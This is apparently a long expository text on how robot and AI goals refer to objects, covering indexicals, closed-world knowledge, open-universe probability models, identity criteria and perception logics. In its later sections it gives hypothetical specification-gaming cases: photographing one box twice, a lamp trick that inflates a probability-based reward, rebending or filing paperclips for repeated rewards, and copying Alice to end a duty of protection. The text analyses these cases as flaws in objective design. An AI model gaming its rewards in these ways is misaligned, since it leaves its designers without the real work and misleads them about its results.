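Their logic has the terms "self" and "now", and defines "here" as Pos(self), the position of self. A formula is true or false relative to a world, an agent and a time. Know(φ) is true if φ holds at every combination of world, agent and time compatible with what the agent knows. An agent can therefore be unsure who or where it is even if it knows every objective fact about the world. A robot called ROB that reads "there is a box where ROB is" learns nothing about what to do unless it knows it is ROB.

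A robot can also convert one kind of knowledge into the other. If its map shows that the only star-shaped object is at (4, 7), and it senses a star-shaped object at its own location, it can conclude that it is at (4, 7).

Indexicals in an order need care, because the robot isn't the speaker. If Alice says "bring me a coffee" and her robot stores "self has coffee", it will fetch a coffee for itself. The designer can replace "self" with Alice's name or with a description such as User(self), meaning "my user".

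In the order "Bring the trolley here", "here" has to mean the place where the robot was when it received the order. If the robot instead tests At(trolley, Pos(self)) at the end, it can meet the goal by driving to the trolley and stopping beside it. Lespérance and Levesque do something similar for objects, with a goal formula for holding something that was at the robot's position before the robot picked it up.

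When someone copies a goal from one robot to another, the formula stays the same, but its indexicals now refer to the new robot. Suppose robot A belongs to Alice and robot B to Bob:

| Stored goal | What it requires in robot A | What it requires in robot B |
|---|---|---|
| HasCoffee(alice) | Alice has coffee | Alice has coffee |
| HasCoffee(User(self)) | Alice has coffee | Bob has coffee |
| Holding(self, r) | A holds the red box | B holds the red box |
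| Holding(A, r) | A holds the red box | A holds the red box |

If two robots each have the goal Holding(self, r), where r is a box, their formulas are the same, but they will compete for the box because "self" refers to whichever robot has the goal. If robot A has the goal Holding(self, r) and robot B has Holding(A, r), their formulas differ, but B will help A get the box.

Whether the reference ought to shift depends on why someone is copying the goal. A manufacturer that installs "obey my user" on a thousand robots wants each of them to obey a different person. If A's battery is running low and B takes over its errand, the coffee should still go to Alice. In that case A has to replace the indexicals before passing on the goal, putting "alice" for "my user" and coordinates for "here". B then needs to know its own coordinates to find the place. (Copying a whole robot, memories included, raises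 the further question of which one is the original.)

Times can shift in the same way. SADL's "initially" refers to when the agent receives the goal, so it works like "now". Suppose a softbot receives the renaming order at nine, renames paper.tex to kr.tex, and crashes before reporting this. Alice then starts a new draft called paper.tex. At noon a second softbot receives a copy of the order. For this softbot, the file initially named paper.tex is the new draft, and renaming it to kr.tex with the ordinary Unix command would overwrite the finished paper. If the order had specified nine o'clock, the second softbot would have had nothing left to rename.

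## Goals about objects the system has not yet identified

One command gave the softbot a full list of the Mitchells at CMU. A household robot has no such command for boxes. If it has carried two boxes into the kitchen and sees no others, it may or may not have brought every box there:

∀x (Box(x) → Brought(x, k))

A robot can confirm "A box is in the kitchen" by getting one good look at a box there. "Every box is in the kitchen" is much harder to confirm, because a single unseen box behind the sofa would make it false. "Bring a second box" requires two different boxes, and the robot may have photographed the same one twice. "Run the blade only while no person is in the kitchen" contains ¬∃x (Person(x) ∧ In(x, k)), where k is the kitchen. No sighting can confirm this condition, because it also covers people the camera has missed.

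### When a missing record counts as "false"

Classical planners avoid these problems by making the closed-world assumption, under which any statement missing from the system's records is treated as false. Russell (2015), in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, describes two similar assumptions about objects. The unique names assumption is that different names refer to different objects, and domain closure is that only named objects exist. In his example, a system knows that Bill is the father of William and of Junior. Under both assumptions, Bill has exactly two children. Without them, he has at least one, since William and Junior could be the same boy, and he could have any number of children the system has no names for.

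Under domain closure, a goal about "every" object can be true before the robot has done anything. Zhao and colleagues translate "move any objects in the drawer to the bin" as ∀x InBin(x), where x can match objects that the robot discovers later. While the drawer is shut, the robot has no record of its contents, so nothing in its records contradicts the formula. The goal in one of their example plans also requires the robot to know that the drawer is empty, which it can learn only by opening the drawer. In simulation, their system cleared the drawer in eight of ten runs, while the best alternative did so in one.

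### How XII knows that it has found all the files

Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, describe a planner for the softbot called XII. It does not assume that missing facts are false, but it records where its knowledge is complete. They call this local closed-world knowledge. XII keeps one list of facts that it knows to be true or false, and a second list of the topics that the first one covers completely. To determine whether paper.tex is in the directory /tex, it proceeds as follows:

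1. If the first list contains the statement, XII uses the truth value recorded there.
2. If it doesn't, but the second list contains "all files in /tex", the statement is false.
3. Otherwise the answer is unknown, and XII has to look.

The Unix command `ls -a` shows everything in a directory, so running it adds entries to both lists. Given the goal of printing every file in `/papers`, XII runs this command first. If it finds `a.dvi` and `b.dvi`, it replaces the goal with Printed(a.dvi) ∧ Printed(b.dvi) and plans for that. Sometimes XII doesn't need to list the files, because a single command can act on all of them. For example, `chmod g+r *` makes every file in a directory readable by the user's group, much as a household robot could turn off every lamp at the fuse box without counting them.

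XII's own actions can make its knowledge incomplete again. Suppose it has just read the lengths of all the files in /papers. If it compresses one of them, it no longer knows that file's length. If it moves a new file into the directory, it may not know the new file's length, but it can measure the file to complete its knowledge again. If it moves a file out, its knowledge stays complete because it still knows the lengths of the remaining files.

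Golden and colleagues ran the softbot on two sets of Unix problems, with and without this machinery:

| Problems | Local closed-world knowledge | Plans examined | Steps executed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set (22) | with | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| First set (22) | without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| Second set (14) | with | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| Second set (14) | without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

Without a way to tell when it had seen every file, the softbot ran 16 superfluous ls commands in a typical file search. The difference was greatest for impossible goals, which made up nine of the first 22, because the softbot kept looking when it could have given up quickly.

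XII assumes that its records are correct and that nobody else is creating files in the meantime. The softbot relaxed these assumptions by giving its beliefs expiry times. A directory listing is unusually good evidence because it leaves nothing out and shows each file once. A robot that has searched the study may have missed a box behind the curtain or counted one box twice, so it can't be sure that it has correctly identified "all boxes in the study".

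### Worlds with one box and worlds with four

The robot can instead assign a probability to each way the house might be, including how many boxes there are. In *BLOG*, Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) introduced a language for this, also called BLOG (short for Bayesian logic). A BLOG model describes a random process that builds a possible world by drawing the number of objects, then their properties, then the sensor readings.

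Take a camera that photographs one box in the kitchen at nine o'clock and one at noon. In slightly simplified notation, a model could be:

```
#Box        ~ {1: 0.1, 2: 0.2, 3: 0.3, 4: 0.4}
Colour(b)   ~ {red: 0.5, blue: 0.5}
BoxSeen(s)  ~ Uniform({Box b})
Reported(s) ~ if Colour(BoxSeen(s)) = red
              then {red: 0.8, blue: 0.2}
              else {red: 0.2, blue: 0.8}
```

The sign ~ means "is drawn at random from", b is any box, and s is either of the two sightings. The first line is a number statement, which generates objects, in this case between one and four boxes in the house. The third line makes each box equally likely to be the one in the picture, and the last makes the camera report the wrong colour one time in five. The model is adapted from an example in *BLOG*, a set of slides on the language by Ferris, who takes it from the original work. In that example, somebody draws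 balls from an urn, puts each one back, and wants to know how many balls there are and whether the same one came out twice.

In one possible run, the process draws two boxes (probability 0.2), makes the first red and the second blue (0.25), shows the red one at nine and the blue one at noon (0.25), and reports both colours correctly (0.64). Multiplying these gives the probability of that world, 0.008. According to Milch and colleagues, every BLOG model that meets certain conditions to prevent circular dependence defines exactly one probability distribution over its possible worlds, even though those worlds contain different numbers of objects.

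Now suppose the camera reports red at nine and blue at noon. The simplest way to use this evidence is to generate many worlds and discard those in which the camera reports anything else. Of 1,000 worlds, about 214 remain, and in about 64 of these both pictures show the same box. The probability that the robot has seen only one box is 64/214, or about 0.3, even though the reported colours differ. If both reports had been red, the probability would be 0.48. Researchers call this uncertainty about whether two sightings are of the same object identity uncertainty. The unique names assumption would remove it by treating the two sightings as two boxes.

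The same 214 worlds give a probability for each goal, provided that no box has been in the kitchen without appearing in a picture:

| Goal | Each sighting is a new box and there are no others | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A box has been in the kitchen | true | 1 |
| Two boxes have been in the kitchen | true | 0.70 |
| Every box in the house has been in the kitchen | true | 0.19 |

The last goal is met only if the house has one box, which appears in both pictures, or two boxes, which appear in one picture each.

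"No person" needs a model in which an object can exist without causing any report, which BLOG allows. In its standard radar example, an aircraft may or may not produce a blip, and some blips come from no aircraft. Suppose the number of people in the kitchen follows a Poisson distribution (a common choice for counts) with a mean of 0.1, and the camera detects each person with a probability of 0.9. Before the robot looks, the chance that nobody is there is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. After a picture with no detections, the expected number of missed people is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the chance rises to about 99%. If the robot then starts its blade, there is still about a 1% chance that somebody is in the room. The formula ¬∃x (Person(x) ∧ In(x, k)) doesn't specify how sure the robot has to be, so the designer has to add a threshold.

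Models of this kind have worked on real data. Russell recalls that in 2002 the citation database CiteSeer listed more than 120 distinct books by himself and Peter Norvig, because it counted misspelt references to the same book as separate books. An agent relying on that list and told to buy "every book by Russell and Norvig" would have tried to buy them all. A model that inferred which references shared a source had an error rate two to three times lower than CiteSeer's. Another model, NET-VISA, infers earthquakes and explosions from seismic signals, about 90% of which are false alarms. It missed 11.1% of the 27,294 events between magnitude 3 and 4 in 2009, compared with 27.4% for the United Nations' automatic bulletin.

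The drawback is computing time. In 2015, Russell considered general-purpose inference for such languages too slow, and most applications needed their own algorithms. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (Ge, Juba and Nilsson, 2025) introduces a method whose running time grows only polynomially.

### What two sightings are worth

If the designer pays a reward of 1 for each box delivered to the kitchen, the expected reward after the red and blue reports is

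0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7

Another designer may have no use for a single box, perhaps because the two boxes hold the two halves of a bed. If this designer pays 1 only when at least two boxes have arrived, the expected reward is

0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

A robot given a reward of 1 per sighting would get 2 for two sightings, whether it saw the same box twice or two different boxes, and it could increase its reward by photographing the same box again.

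The two rewards based on real boxes can lead to opposite choices. Suppose, before any deliveries, one plan is certain to deliver one box, and another delivers two boxes with probability 0.4 and otherwise none. A robot rewarded per box expects 1 from the first plan and 0.8 from the second. A robot rewarded only for a pair expects 0 and 0.4. After the two sightings, fetching one more box that is certainly new adds 1 to the reward per box but only 0.3 to the reward for a pair. If the trip reduces the reward by 0.5, only the robot rewarded per box should go.

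Finding out whether the two sightings were of the same box also has a value. Suppose the robot is rewarded for having a pair of boxes, and a trip to fetch another box subtracts 0.25 from the reward. If the robot makes the trip without checking, its average gain is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. If it checks first, it makes the trip only when it needs to, and its average gain before subtracting anything for the check is 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. It should therefore make a reliable check, such as going back to the kitchen and counting, if doing so subtracts no more than 0.175 from the reward.

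In these calculations the reward depends on the boxes, and the robot uses its probabilities only to choose what to do. If the designer rewards the robot according to its own estimate of the probability that there are two boxes, it can gain reward from errors, as it could with the red cushion. Before any report, the probability that both pictures show the same box is 0.4. Two reports of different colours lower it to 0.3, and two of the same colour raise it to 0.48. Ordinary observation doesn't change the estimate on average. But a robot can make the reports differ by switching on a blue lamp before photographing the red box again. The model doesn't include the lamp, so the estimated probability of two boxes rises, and so does the robot's reward.

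### Acting on a box that nobody has found

A BLOG model gives probabilities but doesn't specify which actions to take. Researchers model choices under this kind of uncertainty as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which adds observations and their probabilities in each state to an ordinary Markov decision process. The system can't see the state, so it chooses actions based on a belief, which is a probability distribution over states.

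Combining the two by letting actions take objects as arguments, as in PickUp(b), can give the robot in the model abilities that the real robot lacks. Suppose a storeroom holds four closed boxes, one of which contains Alice's letters. In each possible world, the term LetterBox refers to whichever box holds the letters, so PickUp(LetterBox) always picks up the right one. A planner that can use this action calculates a 100% chance of success without opening any box, while a real robot that chose without looking inside would be right one time in four.

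Observations can be misspecified in the same way. Suppose the modelled camera reports "box 2 is red", using the number the model assigned when it generated the box. The model then leaves no uncertainty about whether two sightings were of the same box, although that uncertainty remains in the real kitchen.

Srivastava, Russell and colleagues extended a language for open-universe probability models to decision problems in *First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs* (2014). They found that describing what an agent can observe and do is difficult, and they defined the meaning of such descriptions so that the resulting POMDP is provably consistent with the agent's sensors and actuators. Their method can solve problems such as seeing a new object and picking it up, which earlier methods could neither represent nor solve.

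To be consistent with the sensors, the storeroom example would have the camera deliver only a sighting s, with a position and an appearance, and the available command would be PickUp(s), which grasps whatever caused s. The sighting then serves as a rigid designator. PickUp(LetterBox) is no longer a command, so a plan has to include opening boxes. Opening three is enough, because if the letters aren't in any of those, they are in the fourth.

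*TAMPAgent* (Mishra, Degirmenci and colleagues, November 2026) describes a robot planner that enforces a similar restriction through the types of its actions. A vision-language model plans with three actions: detect, pick and place. The system's belief about an apple's location can start as a phrase such as "possibly on the brown table", but pick accepts only a position estimate from a depth camera, which the robot has to get from an earlier detect. On simulated kitchen tasks, the system succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 57.2% and 61.1% for two systems in which a model calls the robot's tools directly, without a planner to check the constraints on each action.

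### Guessing what is in the cupboards

A robot needs some reason to look in one place before another, and people can supply one even for objects the robot has never observed. Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018), in *Integrating Human-Provided Information Into Belief State Representation Using Dynamic Factorization*, give the example of telling a rescue robot that two victims are probably in the same room. If the robot stored a separate probability distribution for each victim's position, it would lose this information and could not use one victim's location to help find the other. Their method joins the two distributions when such a message arrives and splits them again when the connection between them no longer matters.

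More recent systems get their suggestions from language models. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes explicit hypotheses, such as "there may be a plate in fridge2". This hypothesis adds a provisional object, plate*, to the planner's world. Hypotheses usually come with a condition for testing them. To test this one, the robot has to be at the fridge with the door open. A further hypothesis, that plate* is orange, makes sense only if the plate exists, and the robot has to be holding the plate to test it. If a hypothesis has no test condition, the system assumes it is true.

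This approach suits goals that begin with ∃, such as serving a hot veggie burger at a desk, because one confirmed burger satisfies the goal. It is less useful for goals about "every plate". Rejecting the hypothesis about fridge2 rules out only one place, and nothing prompts the robot to open a cupboard for which the language model produced no hypothesis. The robot would still need something like XII's second list to determine when it had finished.

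In *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model takes an order such as "prepare the kitchen for a party" and generates several guesses about which objects might be wanted, where each should go, and where the hidden ones might be now. Each combination is a possible world with a weight. When the robot opens a container, the planner discards the worlds that don't match what the robot observes. For instance, if the worlds with juice in the fridge had a total weight of 0.8 and the fridge contains none, only 0.2 remains. That is below the threshold of 0.3, so the planner queries the language model for new worlds to replace the missing 0.8. The robot can pick up only objects that are currently visible.

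Tang and colleagues tested the planner, Tru-POMDP, on 300 tasks in five simulated kitchens with up to 20 objects and 29 closed places to search. On tasks with at least three unknown target objects, two methods that let a language model choose each action succeeded less than 20% of the time, or about 40% with a fuller description of the task. Tru-POMDP did consistently better. A search-based planner with a fixed list of objects exceeded the ten-minute limit on every task, and it could not have completed any task whose target was missing from its list.

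The experiments assumed that the robot sees everything in an open area without error, so they tested uncertainty about which objects exist and where, but not about whether two sightings were of the same object. Zhao and colleagues must match sightings, which they do by location and description. If somebody moves a delivered box across the kitchen between two pictures, a robot using this method may record it as a second box. "Two boxes delivered" would then be true in the robot's records, even though the room contains only one box.

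## What counts as the same object over time

A robot that never looked away could tell that the box across the kitchen is the one it delivered earlier. But if somebody replaces the box's lid, then its base, then each side in turn, people who watched the whole process can still disagree about whether it is the box the robot was told to look after.

### What the equality sign leaves open

Logicians call the two usual axioms for "=" reflexivity and substitution:

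∀x (x = x)

x = y → (φ(x) → φ(y))

The symmetry and transitivity of identity follow from reflexivity (x = x) and the substitution of equals. If x = y, we can replace the first x in x = x with y to get y = x. If x = y and y = z, we can replace y in x = y with z to get x = z.

The designer gives the predicate a time so that an object can change without violating substitution, which doesn't allow a red box to equal a box that isn't red. Red(x, 9) and ¬Red(x, 12) can both be true of one box that somebody painted at ten. But the axioms don't determine whether m, the box in the kitchen at nine, is the same box as n, the one there at noon. One interpretation can make m = n true and another can make it false, while both agree with every report of colours and positions. Someone has to add a condition, specific to boxes, that determines when m = n.

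### Directions, dogs and hours

Gottlob Frege gave the standard example of such a condition in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). Two lines have the same direction if and only if they are parallel:

direction(a) = direction(b) ↔ a ∥ b

Two lines have the same direction if and only if they are parallel. The second half of this rule doesn't mention directions, so anyone who can compare lines can tell whether they are dealing with one direction or two. Philosophers call such a rule an identity criterion. It works only because "parallel" is reflexive (if we count a line as parallel to itself), symmetric and transitive. "Within one degree of parallel" would fail because it isn't transitive, and ninety one-degree turns would make a direction equal to the one at right angles to it.

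Nouns such as "dog", which philosophers call sortal terms, come with an identity criterion. Guarino and Welty (2000), in *A Formal Ontology of Properties*, contrast the questions "Is that a dog?" and "Is that my dog?" A test for being a dog answers only the first. "Red thing" also has a clear test, but it gives no way to count the red things in a room, since a red table has red legs. *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* treats determining where each instance ends as a separate requirement. A definition of "box" therefore has to settle which things are boxes, where each box ends, and whether a box is the same one as before. A definition of "tidy" only has to classify rooms that have already been told apart.

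Guarino and Welty turn Quine's demand for "no entity without identity" into the design rule that everything in a system's domain must fall under some property that carries an identity criterion, a way to determine whether two things are the same. ID numbers don't satisfy this rule. Guarino and Welty point out that a unique ID in a database identifies a description of a dog, and two descriptions can be of the same dog. The ID "H123" in Olivieri and colleagues' warehouse formula has the same weakness. If the robot identifies boxes by their stickers, it can move the H123 sticker to a nearer box, which will then count as H123.

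Guarino and Welty built these ideas into OntoClean, a method for checking the hierarchies of concepts in information systems. It begins by asking which properties are rigid. A property φ is rigid if nothing that has it could lack it:

∀x (φ(x) → □φ(x))

where □ means "necessarily". (A rigid name keeps its object, while a rigid property keeps its instances.) "Person" is normally rigid. "Student" is the opposite, which they call anti-rigid, because every student could stop being one.

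The next question is whether the property carries an identity criterion. Let x be a φ that exists at time t, and y a φ that exists at time t′. A relation Γ is a necessary condition for identity if

x = y → Γ(x, y, t, t′)

and a sufficient one if the arrow also holds in the other direction. Extra clauses exclude trivial choices of Γ. For "person", Γ might be "x has the same fingerprints at t as y has at t′". Guarino and Welty don't claim that this is the right criterion for people. Their method shows what follows if a designer adopts it.

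In this system, only rigid properties can supply their own criterion of identity, and the student example shows why. A registration number identifies a student within one school, but a person who changes schools gets a new number. If a recruiting program receives a reward of 1 for each new student and tells students apart by registration number, it can receive 2 for the same person.

Properties with incompatible identity criteria can't share any instances. An amount of matter stays the same only while it has the same parts, but people survive having their parts replaced, so no person is an amount of matter. A clay statue has to keep roughly its present shape to continue existing, but the clay doesn't. A robot that squashes the statue into a ball destroys the statue but preserves the clay, so the robot's model needs separate records for the statue and the clay.

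*An Overview of OntoClean* (Guarino and Welty, 2004) describes a real proposal to class every time interval as a time duration. Two durations of an hour are the same duration, but one o'clock to two next Tuesday and two o'clock to three next Wednesday are different intervals. The proposal would therefore count them as both one thing and two. If "hour" meant a duration, a robot ordered to clean for two different hours each week could never comply, because there is only one duration of an hour.

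### The ship and its planks

The standard puzzle comes from Plutarch, who writes that the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing its rotten planks. Thomas Hobbes added a second ship, built from the discarded planks. Once every plank has been replaced, one at a time, is the original the repaired ship or the one built from the old planks?

If a ship is the same only while it has the same parts, the original is in the shed, and the ship in the harbour stopped being the original when the first plank was replaced. Guarino and Welty use this criterion for regions of space as well as for matter, and note that a region therefore can't expand. If sameness depends on a continuous path, the original is in the harbour, because an unbroken series of slightly different ships leads from the first week to the last. If it depends on function, the original is whichever ship does the old job,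 such as carrying the city's yearly delegation to Delos, even if that is a third ship, bought new.

Loosening the parts criterion doesn't work either. Suppose two ships count as the same if they share at least 90 planks. The ship in week 0 is the same as the ship in week 10, which is the same as the ship in week 20. But the ships in weeks 0 and 20 share only 80 planks, so the relation isn't transitive and can't be identity. The designer can restore transitivity by counting two ships as the same whenever a chain of ships connects them, each sharing at least 90 planks with the next, but this turns the parts criterion into a version of the path criterion.

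### Paying for the same paperclip twice

Suppose a system earns a reward of 1 for each new paperclip. A clip x is new at time t if it differs from every clip that existed earlier:

New(x, t) ↔ Clip(x, t) ∧ ∀y ∀t′ (t′ < t ∧ Clip(y, t′) → ¬(x = y))

The formula is exact, but what it rewards depends on the criterion for "=". One criterion could count two clips as the same if they consist of exactly the same metal, another if an unbroken series of clips connects them, and a third if they hold the same bundle of papers together.

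| What the system does | Same parts | Continuous path | Same function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bends fresh wire into a clip for a loose bundle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Straightens a clip, bends it back and returns it to its bundle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Files a little metal off a clip | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves a clip to a loose bundle | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the continuous path criterion, the system can collect rewards by repeatedly straightening and rebending the same clip. A straightened wire isn't a clip, so the path ends there and the next bend starts a new one. If making a clip from fresh wire takes ten seconds and rebending an old one takes four, the system gets 360 rewards an hour from fresh wire and 900 from rebending, but after an hour of rebending it still has only one clip. Under the parts criterion, the system can collect rewards by filing a clip, because each stroke removes material and so leaves what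 counts as a different clip. If each stroke removes a tenth of a milligram, a half-gram clip yields 1,000 rewards by the time it has lost a fifth of its weight.

Only genuine production earns a reward in every column, so a cautious designer might reward a clip only if it is new by all three criteria. The system can still earn that reward without making an additional clip by combining the tricks. It straightens a clip, files a little off the wire, bends it back and puts it on another bundle. The clip then counts as new by all three criteria because it has different parts, a broken path and a different function.

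A better objective avoids "new" altogether. If the designer rewards the number of clips that exist at the end, none of these tricks increases the reward, and the formula doesn't need to compare clips at different times, though it still needs a rule for telling two clips apart at one moment. If clips leave the factory before the end, the designer can require that none of a clip's metal has ever been in a clip before. This is stricter than any of the three criteria, and it gives no reward for clips made with wire from old clips, which somebody might want.

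### When Alice becomes two people

Suppose a robot has to keep Alice safe, and some process then turns her into two people, b and c. Both have her memories and an equally good claim to be her. They can't both be Alice:

1. alice = b
2. alice = c
3. b = alice, from line 1 by symmetry
4. b = c, from lines 3 and 2 by transitivity

But b is in the kitchen and c is in the study, so line 4 is false, and at least one of the first two lines must be false too. The objective G Safe(alice) therefore protects at most one of b and c. If the designer decides that alice is b, the robot can let c come to harm. Some philosophers add a rule that a person survives only if there is no rival candidate. Under this rule, Alice ceases to exist when she divides, so if protecting her takes a lot of resources, the robot can end its duty by copying her.

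Derek Parfit, in *Personal Identity* (1971), considered a person whose two brain halves go into two different bodies. If only one transplant succeeded, the person would survive. A second success can't make the outcome as bad as death, so Parfit concluded that survival in the sense we care about doesn't require identity. What matters is a relation of mental continuity, which one person can have to several later ones. For an objective, this means replacing "=" with a predicate:

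∀x (Continues(x, alice) → Safe(x))

With ∃ and ∧ in place of ∀ and →, the objective requires only one safe continuer, so an AI could copy Alice and then be less careful with each continuer.

David Lewis disagreed with Parfit in *Survival and Identity* (1976). He holds that a person is a series of momentary stages, and that two people can share stages as two roads can share a stretch. On this view there were two people all along, who overlapped until the division. Identity keeps its usual logic, because b and c were never the same person. But this means the number of people in the kitchen today depends on what happens tomorrow. Lewis answers that we ordinarily count people who share their present stage as one. Before the division, the name "alice" doesn't single out either of them, so a cautious robot would require the order to be true whichever one the name stands for.

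Another approach also draws on Lewis, who explained what might have happened to Alice in terms of her counterparts, people in other possible worlds who resemble her closely enough. Theodore Sider and others apply the same idea to times. "Alice will always be safe" is then true if all her later counterparts are safe, and "Alice will at some point be home" is true if one of them gets home. Since resemblance isn't identity, she can have two counterparts at once. The temporal operator ("always" or "at some point") determines whether all her counterparts or at least one must meet the condition, a choice that Parfit's version left to the designer.

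Peter Geach rejected the idea that there is a single identity relation. He argued that "x is the same as y" is incomplete without a noun, and that x can be the same F as y without being the same G. The ship in the harbour could be the same ship as the original but a different collection of planks. In the division case, b and c could be the same person in different bodies. The designer then has to restrict substitution, because otherwise "b is in the kitchen" would imply "c is in the kitchen".

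| Approach | People before the division | People after | What "keep Alice safe" requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is identical to b | 1 | 2 | b is safe |
| Parfit's continuity | 1 | 2 | everyone who continues Alice is safe |
| Lewis's overlapping persons | 2, counted as 1 | 2 | b and c are safe, if the order must hold on both readings of "alice" |
| Counterparts over time | 1 | 2 | all Alice's later counterparts are safe |
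| Geach's relative identity | 1 | 1 | everything that is the same person as Alice is safe |

Under all of the last four approaches, the robot has to protect both. The approaches differ when the result depends on a count. In Hibbard's scheme, 150 software copies of one person outvoted 100 people. If the rule counted persons in Geach's way, the copies would share one vote. That would stop the takeover, but it would be hard to defend if the copies had lived separate lives for fifty years.

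### Evans's argument against vague identity

Perhaps nothing settles which ship is the original. *Can There Be Vague Objects?* (Evans, 1978) argues that any such indeterminacy can't be due to vagueness in the ships themselves.

1. ∇(a = b). This is the assumption Evans wants to refute.
2. So b has the property of being a thing such that it is indeterminate whether it is a.
3. ¬∇(a = a). It isn't indeterminate whether a is itself.
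4. So a lacks the property in line 2.
5. So ¬(a = b), because b has a property that a lacks.

Line 5 uses the substitution rule in reverse. It doesn't quite contradict line 1, since "a is not b" and "it is indeterminate whether a is b" are different statements. Evans adds that if "definitely" obeys the strong modal logic S5, each line can be strengthened to give the conclusion that a is definitely not b, which does contradict line 1. Priest (2021) objects in *Evans' Argument and Vague Objects* that S5 rules out higher-order vagueness.

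Priest's main reply is that substitution fails inside "it is indeterminate whether". In his model, as in variable reference logic, a vague object is a function from precisifications to exact objects. For the ships, this looks as follows:

| | If parts decide | If a continuous path decides |
|---|---|---|
| The original ship (a) | ship in the shed | ship in the harbour |
| The ship in the harbour (b) | ship in the harbour | ship in the harbour |
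| a = b | false | true |

Because a = b holds in only one column, its truth is indeterminate, so line 1 is true. Line 3 is also true, since a = a holds in both columns. But line 5 is false in the right-hand column, so the argument has true premises and a false conclusion. The fault resembles replacing the name r with "the box nearest the door" in a goal.

The same model works with times in place of precisifications, as Priest mentions in a note. An object is then a function that gives one temporal part for each moment. Lewis's b and c have the same part at every moment before the division and different parts afterwards, so "b = c" is true at the earlier times and false at the later ones.

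Priest also observes that vague boundaries need not produce vague identities. The mountain that Nepalese speakers call Sagarmāthā and Tibetan speakers call Chomolungma has no exact edge, but every way of drawing Sagarmāthā's edge also draws Chomolungma's, so they are definitely the same mountain.

Lewis thought that critics had misread Evans. According to a University of Manchester page about Lewis's letters, he took the argument to support the view that vagueness belongs to language. The step from line 1 to line 2 is valid if a and b are precise names, but it fails if one is a vague name that could stand for either of two exact ships. On this reading, Evans showed that indeterminate identity always comes from the names. Barnes (2009) defends vagueness in the world, and answers Evans by using counterparts to treat identity across precisifications, as Lewis did for identity across possible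 worlds. *Gareth Evans's argument against vague identity* concludes that a believer in vague objects can object to every step. Heck, in *That There Might Be Vague Objects (So Far as Concerns Logic)*, finds little agreement even about what is in dispute.

A designer doesn't have to settle whether the vagueness lies in the ship or in the phrase "the original ship". Either way, a robot ordered to burn everything in the shipyard except the original ship needs someone to decide which ship counts as the original. Until someone decides, the cautious policy is to burn neither ship.

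### The same pedestrian from frame to frame

Engineers who test the vision systems of self-driving cars need formulas about objects that persist through a video. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, explain why ordinary temporal logics for signals don't suffice. The number of objects varies from frame to frame, and these logics can't compare an object in one frame with an object in another. Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) adds both abilities. It has quantifiers over the objects in a frame, and a formula can carry an object it has picked out into later frames. The objective that LTLfMT couldn't express, that some box is picked up and the same box is later delivered, has a natural form in this style:

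F ∃u (PickedUp(u) ∧ X F ∃v (u = v ∧ Delivered(v)))

Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, add spatial operators such as overlap and call the result Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic. One of their requirements is that an object can't vanish from the middle of the picture unless something is hiding it. Slightly simplified, it is

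G ∀u (Sure(u) ∧ Central(u) ∧ X ∀v ¬(u = v) → ∃w (¬(u = w) ∧ Overlap(u, w)))

Sure(u) means that the system detected u with high confidence, and Central(u) means that u is away from the edges of the picture. The part with X is true if no object v in the next frame is the same object as u. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used the formula to check the labels of KITTI, a public collection of recordings from a moving car. They found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of the 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, their software flagged three faulty frames in less than two seconds. Checking an arbitrary formula can take far longer, but they identify a fragment of the logic that can be checked in polynomial time.

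In these formulas, u = v means that two detections have the same ID number. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that a tracking program has assigned the numbers correctly, and their own example shows what happens otherwise. It consists of six frames taken 0.04 seconds apart. Judging by the positions of the boxes around them, two pedestrians received these numbers:

| Frame | Pedestrian on the left | Pedestrian on the right |
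|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | none | 3 |
| 2 | none | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | none |
| 5 | 3 | none |

Between frames 0 and 1, "object 3" jumps 355 pixels to the right. One requirement is that an object that leaves the picture on the right may return within a second only from the right. The recording satisfied this requirement, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues explain that the mixed-up object numbers kept the "if" part of the formula from applying where it should have.

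As a substitute for ID numbers, they also suggest counting two detections as the same object if their boxes overlap and they have the same class, such as "car" or "cyclist". This is a continuous path criterion with a condition on kind, and it should work if the camera takes pictures often enough. But they also require that an object not change class until it disappears, and this criterion makes that requirement useless. Detections with different classes never count as the same object, so every video meets the requirement. The requirement came from a 2018 accident in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the system failed to settle on one class, so it couldn't predict where the pedestrian was going.

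Balakrishnan and colleagues ran their monitor, PerceMon, on a detector and a tracker in simulated traffic, with a cyclist crossing a dark road and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping out. With ten objects in view, the monitor needed about 0.6 milliseconds per frame. One of their two formulas is meant to require that each object's box overlaps its own box in the previous frame by at least 30%. Its core, as printed, is

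∃v (u = v → Overlap(u, v))

where v is an object in the previous frame. This is true whenever the previous frame contained any object other than u, because that object makes the "if" part false. In a street with two cars, it checks nothing. Replacing → with ∧ would repair it, though newly arrived objects would then need an exemption.

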